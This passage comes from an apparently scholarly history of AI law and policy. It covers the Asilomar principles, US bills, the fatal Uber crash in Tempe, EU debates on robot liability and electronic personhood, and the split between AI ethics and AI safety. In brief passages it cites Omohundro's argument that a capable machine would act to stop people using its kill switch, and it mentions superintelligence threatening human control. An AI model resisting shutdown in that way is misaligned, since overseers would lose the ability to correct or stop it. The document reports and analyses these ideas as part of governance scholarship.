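The 90% threshold explains much of the wording. A company that cannot verify its system may decide that verification was not feasible. The word "stakeholders" implies an interest in the consequences but no duty to pay for them. Failure transparency would be the most useful principle in court, since Vladeck's hardest cases were accidents that nobody could explain. Another principle was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis, Sutskever and Amodei all went on to lead or help found competing companies, which gave them a reason to want such cooperation but also made it difficult.

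The statement on existential risk went further than either report of October 2016. If effort should be proportional to a risk's expected impact, even a small chance of human extinction deserves a great deal of effort.

In August 2018 California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles in Assembly Concurrent Resolution 215. Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the Assembly, introduced the resolution, and it passed without opposition. It expressed the legislature's opinion and placed no duties on developers, but it put a statement about existential risk from AI on the record of the state where most of the leading American companies were based.

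### Musk and the governors

Musk had tentatively called for oversight of AI in 2014. On 15 July 2017 he told the National Governors Association in Rhode Island that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation. He said governments usually regulate after something has gone wrong and people have complained for years, which would be too late with AI. One of his examples, a version of the paperclip argument with a more plausible goal, was a system told to maximise the value of a portfolio of shares. It might buy shares in defence companies, bet against consumer goods and start a war.

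Doug Ducey, the governor of Arizona, had spent much of his time in office removing regulations, and he asked what policymakers should do beyond slowing things down. Musk answered that a public agency should first learn about AI and write rules only once it understood the problem. This was a modest request after an alarming introduction, and it was close to what Calo had proposed in 2014.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks criticised Musk in an interview with TechCrunch, arguing that a regulation has to change somebody's behaviour, so Musk ought to say which behaviour he wanted to change. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, responded on Twitter with "One word: Sigh." Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called doomsday talk irresponsible, and Calo thought it distracted officials from more immediate problems.

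Brooks was right that Musk had no rule to propose, but Scherer had published one in 2016. Musk's reasoning was less eccentric than his critics suggested, since it resembled Shavell's case for rules that apply before harm occurs. But nobody in 2017 knew what an inspector should look for.

### Two bills in Congress

In December 2017 Senator Maria Cantwell and Representative John Delaney, both Democrats, introduced the FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act with Republican co-sponsors. It would have set up a committee to advise the Secretary of Commerce on subjects including competitiveness, jobs, bias, and who should be responsible when an AI system breaks the law. The bill defined artificial general intelligence, probably the first federal bill to do so, but included no safety standard or liability rule. The bill was close to the first step Musk had asked for. Neither the Senate nor the House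 version got out of committee before that Congress ended in January 2019.

The SELF DRIVE Act came closer to becoming law and would have done more. The House of Representatives passed it on a voice vote in September 2017. It had four main parts:

1. States could no longer regulate the design, construction or performance of driverless cars, though they would keep control of licensing, insurance and traffic law.
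2. Manufacturers would have to certify to the federal government that they had assessed the safety of their cars. The government could not make them wait for it to review the certificate.
3. A company could sell many more cars that did not meet existing standards, such as cars without a steering wheel. The limit would rise from 2,500 a year to 25,000 and eventually to 100,000, if the company showed that they were at least as safe overall.
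4. Compliance with federal standards would not exempt anyone from liability under the common law.

Unlike a company certified under Scherer's scheme, a carmaker would write its own certificate, which would give it no protection in court. American carmakers already certified their own compliance with safety standards, but those standards did not cover self-driving software.

The protection for lawsuits was also weaker than it looked. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver had sued because her car had no airbag. The Supreme Court held that a similar clause in the existing law did not protect her claim, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. If regulators had given manufacturers a similar choice about pedestrian detection, someone like Mrs Arnold might have lost her case for the same reason.

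A Senate committee approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, in October 2017. Several Democratic senators, including Dianne Feinstein and Richard Blumenthal, then held it up because they thought it did too little to ensure safety and prevented states from filling the gap. Trial lawyers also wanted to stop companies from forcing injured passengers into private arbitration. During the dispute, a driverless car killed someone. Supporters revised the bill and tried to attach it to a spending bill in December 2018, but they ran out of time.

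### A death in Tempe

Uber moved some of its test cars to Arizona in December 2016, after California revoked their registrations because the company had no testing permit. Governor Ducey publicly welcomed them. On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crossing. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and software, and Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

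The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in its 2019 report:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | Changed its classification repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle and "other" |
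| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Identified a bicycle in its path that it could not steer round, and began a one-second pause |
| 0.2 | 40 mph | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gently |

The sensors worked, but each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path. Its designers had also not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road outside a crosswalk.

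Uber's engineers had added the one-second pause because the system often raised false alarms and they did not want the car to brake hard for no reason. After the pause, the car would brake hard if it could still avoid a collision. Otherwise it would only slow down gently and warn the operator. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, to prevent the two systems from interfering with each other.

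Rough calculations suggest that the car could have stopped in time if it had braked when its radar first detected Herzberg. It was about 350 feet away, and hard braking (0.7 times gravity) would have stopped it in less than 100. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it was about 72 feet away and could no longer stop in time, but braking immediately would have cut the impact speed from 39 mph to about 19 mph, which most pedestrians survive.

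The car mostly followed a bad specification, which Russell and colleagues would call a failure of validity and a lawyer would call a design defect. Uber had accepted slower reactions to real hazards in exchange for fewer false alarms, the sort of trade-off that Learned Hand's formula requires. It relied on Vasquez to compensate for the slower reactions, but had recently cut the number of people in each car from two to one.

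Vasquez had been streaming a television programme on a phone and looked down for about a third of the trip. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising operators weakly and doing nothing to counter their tendency to lose attention when a machine usually works. It traced these failings to an inadequate safety culture. It listed Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing as further factors.

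The board does not decide liability, and no civil court ruled on it. Uber reached a confidential settlement with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this outcome. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the company.

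The settlement was probably good for the family, but it prevented a long-awaited test case on whether a jury would compare the car with an average driver or with a better design.

The accident was also weak evidence about driverless cars in general. The White House report had put American road deaths at about one per 100 million miles, and Uber's test cars had driven roughly three million. If they were exactly as safe as human drivers, the chance of at least one death in that distance was

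1 − e^(−3/100) ≈ 3%.

This suggests that Uber's cars were worse than average, though one death is too little evidence to tell by how much. Showing that a fleet is safer than human drivers, at the usual 5% significance level, would take much more driving, about 300 million miles without a death.

Ducey suspended Uber's tests in Arizona eight days after the crash. Research did not come to the general halt that Moore had feared in Pittsburgh. Uber resumed testing there in December 2018 and sold its self-driving business two years later. The board recommended that federal regulators require developers to submit safety assessments, which were still voluntary.

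### Advice for a larger problem

The institutes concerned with superintelligence spent these years working out what governments should want. In a 2016 working paper, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, Bostrom, Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn did not propose a law. They thought too much was unknown, and that different governments and companies had different powers. They set out criteria by which any of these could judge whether a change was an improvement:

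- **Efficiency.** Develop the technology without needless delay, but invest in safety and keep the ability to coordinate if it turns out to be very dangerous.
- **Allocation.** Spread the benefits widely.
- **Population.** Prevent the mistreatment of digital minds, and prepare for the possibility that people could copy them in huge numbers.
- **Process.** Make sure that decision-makers understand the technology and can act quickly when circumstances change.

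The paper argued that everyone should have a share of the gains from superintelligence, because its developer would expose everyone on Earth to a risk, whether or not they had agreed to it. This argument bears on the lawyers' problem. Since damages are useless after extinction, a claim on the gains is one of the few forms of compensation available. The paper did not explain how to make a successful developer share the gains.

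Dafoe's *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* (2018) turned such concerns into a list of questions for social scientists. Its three parts covered what AI might become capable of, how governments and companies would compete over it, and what institutions would ideally govern it. Dafoe was particularly worried that a race between powerful countries would lead developers to neglect safety. A national liability law does little to prevent this, because a country that fears losing the race may protect its own companies from lawsuits.

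*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), by Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 others, dealt with deliberate misuse, which "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had set aside. It grew out of a workshop organised by the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to a submission to REF, the British assessment of university research. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, make new ones possible, and make attacks better targeted and harder to trace. In one of their scenarios, someone hides a bomb in a cleaning robot and slips it in among the identical robots that clean a finance ministry. It cleans with them until it recognises the minister's face, then approaches and explodes.

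Tracing that robot to its manufacturer would not help the minister's family much, because courts often treat someone else's deliberate crime as a superseding cause, which relieves the manufacturer of liability. Brundage and colleagues focused mainly on prevention. They wanted policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to consider how others might misuse their work before publishing it. OpenAI, some of whose staff had helped write the report, applied the second idea in February 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

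## 2015–2020: the European Union debates robots and liability

On 20 January 2015 the legal affairs committee of the European Parliament set up a working group on robots and AI, apparently by coincidence just eight days after the Future of Life Institute published its open letter. The committee mainly wanted to draft rules of civil law, under which injured people claim compensation. But Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, included a warning about the survival of the human species in the first draft of its report.

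### The 1985 directive

Europe already had a law on defective products, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985). The directive describes liability without fault as the only adequate way to share out the risks of modern production. An injured person must prove the damage, the defect, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, given how the producer presented it, how people were likely to use it, and when the producer put it into circulation. Importers and the makers of faulty components are liable too, and the victim can recover the whole loss from any of them.

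Suppose a courier firm buys a delivery robot that keeps learning from its trips. After 18 months, it has learned to save time by cutting across a cycle lane, and it knocks down a cyclist. The cyclist would face three difficulties.

The first is what counts as a product. The directive covers "all movables", including electricity, but does not mention software. The robot is a product, and bad software inside it can make it defective. But if a separate company supplied the navigation program over the internet, that program might be a service. The cyclist could sue the robot's manufacturer, but perhaps not the company that made the mistake. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, wrote in its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that some stand-alone software was still difficult to classify.

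A producer can escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product into circulation. The manufacturer would argue that the robot learned the harmful behaviour later, on the road. The cyclist could answer that a robot able to learn such behaviour was defective from the start. The directive does not settle who is right. A producer also has a defence if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, though member states could abolish this defence.

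These arguments matter less if a system stops learning before anyone buys it. The European Commission pointed out that "self-learning" usually meant learning during training, and that medical systems in particular normally stopped learning after that. Such systems may still change through updates, and a law based on a single moment of sale is also poorly suited to those changes.

Finally, the cyclist has to prove the defect, although the code and the robot's records belong to the company. Suppose that her injuries are worth €20,000, that each side spends €30,000 on experts, and that the loser pays for both. With an even chance of winning, she can expect

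0.5 × €20,000 − 0.5 × €60,000 = −€20,000.

She would need a 75% chance of winning just to break even, so she would probably not sue.

The Commission noted that driverless cars need the same insurance as other cars, so someone hit by one can usually claim from the insurer, much as under Britain's 2018 Act. Gaps in liability law were more serious for people harmed by other machines.

The directive also let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect. The cap could be no lower than 70 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro. This matters for software because one faulty program can run on every machine a company has sold. If the program injured 1,000 people who were each owed €100,000, the lowest cap could leave €30 million of the €100 million unpaid.

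### Delvaux's draft

The European Parliament cannot normally propose laws, but it can ask the Commission to do so. On 31 May 2016, Delvaux presented the Parliament's *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules*. The report called for a law on the robots and AI foreseeable over the next 10 to 15 years, with updates if machines became more autonomous than expected.

In an introductory clause of her document on compensation, Delvaux raised Bostrom's control problem. She wrote that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity "within the space of a few decades". If people did not prepare, this could threaten their ability to control what they had made, and perhaps "to ensure the survival of the species".

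The committee had also commissioned a study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, from Nathalie Nevejans, a French law lecturer (Nevejans, 2016). She connected the clause with public warnings by Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. She took the danger seriously and suggested that a new European agency identify research that might endanger humanity and regulate it without necessarily banning it. Her examples included robots that copy themselves and attempts to make a robot conscious.

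Delvaux's draft contained little to reduce such a danger. The model rules in its annex called for designers to include "kill switches" and explained why a robot should be able to undo its actions. These precautions are sensible for a care robot, but Omohundro had argued that a sufficiently capable machine would have a reason to stop people from using the switch.

Anders Sandberg, a colleague of Bostrom's at the Future of Humanity Institute, reviewed the draft in Robohub's *Law-abiding robots* (2016), writing mostly about liability. He thought compulsory insurance might do more than a compensation fund to encourage work on AI safety, but doubted that insurers were ready, since one fault could affect many machines at once. He also criticised the draft for concentrating on robots with bodies even though their autonomy came from software, which might be running in another country.

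His criticism applies particularly to the clause on human survival. Under the draft's definition, a "smart robot" needs a physical support, so a superintelligence that acted only through the internet might not qualify.

### What changed before the vote

The European Parliament adopted its resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017 by more than three votes to one. Members had changed Delvaux's text considerably.

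| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI surpassing human intellect | Possible within a few decades, with a threat to human control and survival | Possible "in the long-term", with no consequences mentioned |
| Basic rule | Strict liability | The Commission should choose between strict liability and "risk management" |
| Robots that learn | The more a robot can learn, the less responsible other parties are | The more it can learn, the more responsible its trainer is |
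| Electronic persons | An option, with "specific rights and obligations" | An option "in the long run", with a duty to pay for damage and no mention of rights |
| European agency | Parliament calls for one | Parliament asks the Commission to consider one |
| Universal basic income | Governments should seriously consider it | Omitted |

The legal affairs committee had removed the warning about survival by 27 January, when it submitted the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) to the full chamber. The documents include no explanation. Nevejans had advised the committee to avoid the term "smart robot" because it might inflame public fears, and members may have worried that mentioning extinction would do the same.

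Parliament cut most of the explanation of the danger but asked for more to be done about it than Delvaux had. The resolution added that humans must have control over intelligent machines "at all times", and it asked governments to support research into the possible long-term risks and opportunities of AI. It stated the demand for control as a principle, with no test for compliance and no penalty for violations.

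The change to the rule on learning robots mattered more for liability. Sandberg had noticed that, under the draft, people might owe nothing if a cleaning robot discovered for itself that it could break windows to reach things. This would have rewarded companies for selling unpredictable machines. The final version made trainers more responsible as a robot's capacity to learn increased. But Parliament still wanted courts to distinguish what a trainer had taught a robot from what the robot had taught itself, which could be very hard in the case of the cyclist's robot.

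Both versions also exaggerated the gap in existing law by describing the 1985 directive as covering only manufacturing defects. The World Economic Forum's *At what point should an intelligent machine be considered a ‘person’?* (2017) repeated this claim, but the directive has no such limit. Nevejans had told the committee that it could apply to inadequate safety systems or warnings, and that courts might attribute some of the harm done by learning robots to a defect.

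### Ways to pay the cyclist

The resolution asked the Commission to study several arrangements, most of which it could combine.

Under strict liability, as Parliament described it, the cyclist would have to prove only that she was injured and that the robot's harmful functioning caused the injury. Unlike under the 1985 directive, she would not need to prove a defect. Strict liability does not determine who pays. Nevejans thought that would remain difficult to decide, though she would in principle hold the programmer of an added program liable if that program caused the damage.

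Risk management, an approach developed by the RoboLaw researchers, places liability on whoever can best reduce the risk and deal with its consequences. Under this approach, either company could be liable, since the manufacturer decides what the robot can learn and the courier firm decides where it goes. Unless the law named one of them in advance, the cyclist might have to pay for a dispute over which was better able to manage the risk.

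Parliament also suggested requiring producers or owners to buy insurance that covered everyone from programmer to user. A fund would pay when there was no insurance, and companies that contributed to it might receive limited liability in return. Each robot would have a number in a public register, so that an injured person could find out who had contributed to the fund and what limits on liability applied.

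Insurance and registration would make compensation easier to collect, but a liability rule would still be needed to determine who owes it. A liability insurer pays only what its customer owes. If the courier firm is liable only for carelessness and was not careless, its insurer owes the cyclist nothing. To be compensated, she would also need strict liability, or a policy that pays regardless of who is liable.

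### The argument over electronic persons

The last option was to make the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" that would have to pay for the damage they cause. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* points out that Parliament was exploring the idea and did not present it as the best solution. In the same resolution, members wrote that for now responsibility must lie with a human.

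Vladeck had already suggested something similar for driverless cars. An electronic person could have a bank account or an insurance policy funded by its manufacturer, programmer and owner. The cyclist would sue one defendant, and the companies could agree in advance how to share the cost. The status might also help with another problem the resolution raised, which was software that negotiates contracts on its own.

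Nevejans's main objection was that the new status would be either unnecessary or unworkable. If a human acted for the robot, as directors act for a company, the law could hold that person liable directly. Without such a person, a machine with no will of its own would have to take part in legal life, which she thought would be impossible for a long time. She considered insurance and a fund much better ways to compensate victims.

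In March 2018 Nevejans wrote an open letter to the Commission against treating robots as persons. In her appeal for signatures, *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, she said she had modelled it on Elon Musk's open letter about dangerous AI. More than 150 experts from 14 countries had signed by April, according to MIT Technology Review's *Europeans are arguing over whether robots should have rights* (2018).

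The signatories objected to the claim that nobody could prove liability for the acts of self-learning robots. They thought it overestimated even the best machines and reflected a view of robots "distorted by science fiction", as Euronews (2018) quoted them. They then rejected three legal models, which UP Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* sets out:

- If the law treated robots like human beings, they would acquire human rights, such as rights to dignity and pay.
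- If it treated them like companies, it would need people to represent and direct them.
- If it treated them like trusts, in which one person manages property for another's benefit, it would still need a human trustee.

The first objection was stronger against Delvaux's draft than against the resolution, which no longer mentioned rights. A legislature can also give an entity some legal powers without giving it human rights, as it does with companies. The other two objections show that people would have to manage an electronic person, but not that the arrangement would fail. Nevejans's dilemma is more persuasive because it concerns what the status would add.

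It was also hard to decide which robots would qualify. The resolution defined autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control. In *Legal Status of Robots* (RENFORCE Blog, 2018), a legal scholar who signed the letter after a seminar in Utrecht asked whether the Game of Life, a computer simulation with a few fixed rules, might be said to take decisions. Speakers at the seminar also doubted that the EU had the power to create such a status, and thought the human part in what robots did could still be traced.

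### A robot with too little insurance

Suppose the cyclist needs lifelong care and her loss is €3 million. If the status made the robot alone liable, and its only asset were a €1 million insurance policy, she could recover at most €1 million. The manufacturer could pay the full €3 million.

If the robot is strictly liable and replaces every other defendant, she receives €1 million instead of the full €3 million she would receive if the manufacturer were strictly liable. The status would cost her €2 million and save the manufacturer at least as much.

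Parliament might have let her sue the manufacturer as well. Suppose that she has a 30% chance of proving a defect under the 1985 directive. Without the robot's policy, she can expect 0.3 × €3 million = €900,000. With it, she receives €1 million for certain and has a 30% chance of the other €2 million, so she can expect

€1 million + 0.3 × €2 million = €1.6 million.

The insurance is what makes her better off. A law could make the courier firm strictly liable and require it to hold the same policy. She would then receive the same €1 million and could claim the rest from the firm's own assets.

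The status would also affect how careful the manufacturer is. If it has sold 10,000 of these robots and they cause one such accident a year, the expected annual harm is €300 per robot. Software that prevents all these accidents would be worth buying at €200 per robot each year. But if the robots are the only defendants, each with €1 million of cover, the software would reduce even perfectly accurate insurance premiums by only €100 per robot, so the manufacturer would save money by leaving the fault in place.

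In a similar case in New York, a taxi owner named William Carlton had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with one or two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. One of the cabs injured John Walkovszky. In 1966 the state's highest court refused to let him claim against Carlton personally on the facts he had first alleged. Electronic personality could make every robot like one of these companies, with little money to compensate victims and an owner shielded from their claims.

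Parliament had partly anticipated the danger by opposing any limit on compensation for injuries merely because a machine had caused them. But a victim owed €3 million could not collect the full amount from a defendant with only €1 million. Parliament would have needed to require much more insurance or keep the manufacturer liable, and either would mostly solve the problem without creating an electronic person.

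Giving robots legal personality could weaken the deterrent against causing a catastrophe. Damages already fail to deter a company when the harm exceeds everything it owns. If the robot is the only defendant, damages are limited to what the robot owns, and its manufacturer can keep that small. In June 2019 an expert group advising the Commission urged governments not to give AI systems legal personality, partly because of this moral hazard, the temptation to take risks at other people's expense. By October 2020 Parliament had also rejected the idea.

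### Strategy and ethics

Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, had called Parliament's text a crucial report, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. He pointed to Sparc, a robotics partnership between the EU and industry that also looked into ethics and law. The Commission published its AI strategy on 25 April 2018, about two weeks after Nevejans's letter. The Commission aimed to raise public and private investment in AI to at least €20 billion by the end of 2020, promised ethics guidelines, and began a review of liability. Nevejans had feared that it would propose electronic persons, but it did not, and it is unclear whether it ever seriously considered them.

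A group of 52 experts from universities, companies and civil society wrote the ethics guidelines, which came out in April 2019. The guidelines set seven requirements for trustworthy AI: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. They were voluntary, and they called for redress when things went wrong but did not settle who should pay.

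Jaan Tallinn of the Future of Life Institute was one of the group's 52 members. In December 2018 the group had published a draft with a short passage on longer-term concerns, which it described as highly controversial among its members. In the final version, the group advised keeping such concerns in mind because of possible "unknown unknowns". A footnote gave artificial general intelligence and superintelligence as examples, but said many people considered them unrealistic. The group was more explicit about these concerns than Parliament had been in its resolution, but it asked for less, since Parliament had wanted research.

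### The liability experts

In March 2018 the Commission set up a separate Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies. Its lawyers published *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* in November 2019. They found that national laws gave victims at least basic protection, but that the results could be unfair and claims too expensive. They thought it unnecessary to give autonomous systems legal personality, because existing people or organisations could and should be held responsible for the harm.

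Their main recommendations would change the cyclist's case as follows:

1. The operator, meaning whoever controls the robot's risks and benefits from its use, is strictly liable, because a robot in a public place may cause serious harm. This would normally be the courier firm. If the manufacturer had more control, through continuing updates and support, it would be liable as the operator.
2. The manufacturer is also liable for defects that appear after the sale, provided it still controls the updates. It cannot argue that nobody could have discovered the defect.
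3. The robot must record what it does, where this is practical. If the records are missing, or the company withholds them, the court presumes that they would have supported the cyclist on the point in question.
4. If several companies supplied parts of one system, and she can show that one part caused the injury but not which, she can recover the whole loss from any of them.
5. Where the possible harm is frequent or severe and operators may be unable to pay, the law may require insurance. A fund can pay victims whose valid claims would otherwise go unmet.

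These proposals address most of the problems with the 1985 directive. The rule on records is especially useful because it gives the company a reason to keep records and hand them over. The fourth proposal resembles Vladeck's "common enterprise", but requires the companies to have been cooperating. The experts also suggested comparing an autonomous system with a human worker until such systems outperform people, and then with other available technology. Vladeck had expected courts to do something similar with driverless cars.

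Andrea Bertolini, who had worked on RoboLaw, was more critical. In *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, he and Episcopo objected that the experts had grouped together technologies with too little in common, and that the line between high and low risk could create legal uncertainty. They also thought the group relied too heavily on rules of evidence. Reversing the burden of proof may help the cyclist win in court, but a rule that names who must pay would more often spare her from having to sue.

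None of the 34 key findings concerns AI that surpasses human intellect. The experts justified strict liability with the example of machines in "non-private environments", such as robots in the street. This was only an example, but it fits a delivery robot much better than a dangerous system that a company is still testing in its own data centre.

### The White Paper

On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, which set out possible laws for public discussion, together with its report on safety and liability. The White Paper proposed compulsory requirements for "high-risk" AI, defined mainly by its sector and use. Developers would have to meet standards for training data, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, and pass an assessment before selling the system. A high-risk system that failed could not be sold, whereas Scherer would have let companies sell uncertified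 systems if they accepted strict liability.

On liability, the European Commission asked for views on three changes. The first would clarify how the 1985 directive treats software and products that change after sale. The second would introduce strict liability, perhaps with compulsory insurance, for AI that exposes the public to serious risks, including systems that manage traffic or electricity networks. The third would make carelessness and causation easier to prove for most other AI. The Commission reasoned that a person injured by AI should have as much protection as someone injured by older technology. It also feared that people would otherwise hesitate to use AI, and that differing national laws would raise costs for companies.

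That standard works for the cyclist because her accident can be compared with older ones, but it gives no guidance on a loss of human control, which has no older equivalent. The White Paper covered injury, property damage, discrimination and loss of privacy, but the Commission did not take up Delvaux's warning about human survival or Parliament's call for research into long-term risks.

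## 2015–2026: disputes over what AI safety covers and where it came from

Many lawyers and researchers agreed with the European Commission's decision to leave superintelligence out of its plans. They thought talk of human extinction distracted from harm that AI was already doing, for example through biased software that advised judges on sentencing. People who feared extinction thought that risk should take priority. The two sides also came to disagree about what "AI safety" meant, and scholars who wrote about the field's history traced it to different origins.

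### Calo's case against the apocalypse

Ryan Calo had sat on the law panel at the Puerto Rico conference and commented on the research priorities of 2015, so he knew the argument about superintelligence well. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2017), he nevertheless left it out of his agenda for lawmakers, which covered justice, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy, and taxes and jobs. He discussed extinction separately at the end and concluded that AI posed no such threat in the foreseeable future.

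He thought nobody knew how to build machines with general intelligence. One computer scientist had told him that after about sixty years of research, robots were roughly as smart as insects. He also found the paperclip maker implausible, because it would have to be simple enough to pursue one arbitrary goal yet clever enough to outwit all of humanity. He was more worried that criminals or terrorists might use AI, but thought this was unlikely to lead to human extinction.

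Calo's strongest argument was that a committee has less time for sentencing software if it spends an afternoon on a hypothetical machine. He feared what the information scientist Solon Barocas called an "AI Policy Winter". But he accepted that even a remote chance of extinction deserved some attention, so he disagreed with Bostrom mainly about how much.

Calo's claim about general intelligence has held up poorly, since by 2026 a single language model could do a wide range of intellectual work. His objection to the paperclip maker has held up better, because he had only called such a machine unlikely, and Bostrom's orthogonality thesis shows only that it is possible. His argument about opportunity cost depends on whether attention to one problem reduces attention to the other, which he did not test. His search had found no congressional hearings on AI before 2016, so the total amount of attention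 was growing quickly.

He was also wary of ethics as a substitute for law. He expected companies to prefer ethical codes to binding rules because the codes carry no penalties. Philosophers also disagree about what the codes should contain. As he put it, "both Kant and Bentham get to say 'should'". A leading scholar of robot law, he knew the literature on both superintelligence and ethics but wanted to keep his subject separate from them.

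### Near-term and long-term

Other writers saw no need to choose between addressing present and future harm. In 2018 Seth Baum, one of the researchers funded by Musk's gift, called the two camps "presentists" and "futurists". He proposed distinguishing instead between people who develop AI out of intellectual curiosity and people who want it to benefit society. Both camps belong to the second group and can support many of the same social norms, technical research and policies. Baum advised futurists to emphasise near-term AI in many cases, because officials and AI researchers were more interested in it.

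Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran research centres at Cambridge, argued in 2019 that the split was a mistake because the two sets of problems were connected. In 2020 Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further and argued that "near-term" and "long-term" each mixed up four questions:

- Does the research concern existing AI or much more capable systems?
- Will the effects come soon, or last a long time?
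- How certain are they?
- How extreme are they?

Whether an AI system already exists, how severe its harm is and how long the effects last are separate questions. A court case about an injury caused by a driverless car involves existing AI and ordinary harm, but the court's rule may last for fifty years. If a terrorist used an existing chatbot to help design a virus, the harm could be extreme.

This is a good reason to drop the two labels, but the point about opportunity cost still holds, because a legislator has to choose what to discuss first. Shared methods are also less useful in law than in engineering, because damages can compensate Mrs Arnold but can't compensate the victims of extinction.

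The labels also became outdated. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, pointed out that a prominent 2020 forecast had put the median date for AI able to transform society about three decades away, but by 2024 many forecasts put it less than ten years away. He thought it confusing to call something "long-term" when it might happen within the decade.

### Does one subject crowd out the other?

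Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who acknowledges that he works mostly on AI safety, quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who began a year's work on AI safety at OpenAI in 2022. Aaronson had assumed that "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant much the same thing, then discovered that the two communities "despise each other".

Häggström found that demands for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from AI ethics, though he had expected them from both sides. He also found that safety researchers seldom objected to ethicists' work. This is one participant's reading of the literature, and he did not count the examples systematically.

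He also set out what the complaint about distraction assumes. Let *A* be the attention people pay to extinction, *B* the attention they pay to present harm, and *C* the total. Then

Δ*B* = Δ*C* − Δ*A*,

so present harm loses attention only if the total grows by less than attention to extinction does. Suppose newspapers print 1,000 articles a year about the dangers of AI, 200 of them on extinction and 800 on present harm. If the number on extinction rises to 500 and the total stays the same, only 500 articles on present harm remain. But if the alarm raises the total to 1,600, there will be 1,100.

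Häggström reports two studies of whether concern about AI safety draws attention away from AI ethics or adds to it, and considers neither conclusive. The first examined several measures of attention and resources after two open letters about extreme risks in the spring of 2023. It found that AI ethics gained substantially during the rest of the year, though the release of GPT-4 that March could explain much of the gain. The second was an experiment in which people became more willing to support action on problems in AI ethics after encountering concerns about AI safety.

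Neither study measured legislators' time, which was the resource at issue in lawmaking. The hearings and drafts of 2016 and 2017 offer some evidence that lawmakers put present concerns ahead of long-term ones. The Commons committee heard a forecast of human-level AI but left it out of its conclusions, and the European Parliament deleted Delvaux's warning about human survival but kept her proposals on liability.

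Häggström thought the more important question was whether the risk of extinction is real. If it is "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker called it, money spent on preventing it is wasted even if no one else loses funding. If the risk is real, the complaint about distraction is much weaker.

### Krueger's account of the name

David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who has long worked on existential risk, wrote in 2026 that people who shared his concerns had adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015. In his view, they wanted to make their work respectable and did so by widening the term to include work such as stopping self-driving cars from crashing.

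According to Krueger, this partly succeeded but diluted the term. When he became a research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, his fellow director called himself an AI safety researcher but did not work on "AI existential safety". Others had promoted that name to undo the dilution. By then many researchers preferred "alignment", and the connotations of the two terms had roughly swapped. One researcher told him that they worked on alignment and had nothing to do with the wilder ideas associated with safety. Krueger thought the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

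Documents from the time support part of this account. Yampolskiy was using the phrase for work on very capable machines in 2011, four years before Krueger's date. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" extended it to ordinary robots in 2016.

The documents contain much less evidence about motives. Tegmark wanted an open letter that both camps could sign, which fits Krueger's explanation. But some of the researchers who wrote about cleaning robots may simply have wanted to prevent accidents. The main evidence for the claim about legitimacy is a participant's memory, recorded about a decade later.

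Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) also argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Their evidence is MIRI's explanation of why it studied the subject, which they quote without a date. Yampolskiy's paper is better evidence for the same conclusion.

### Creep from an engineering baseline

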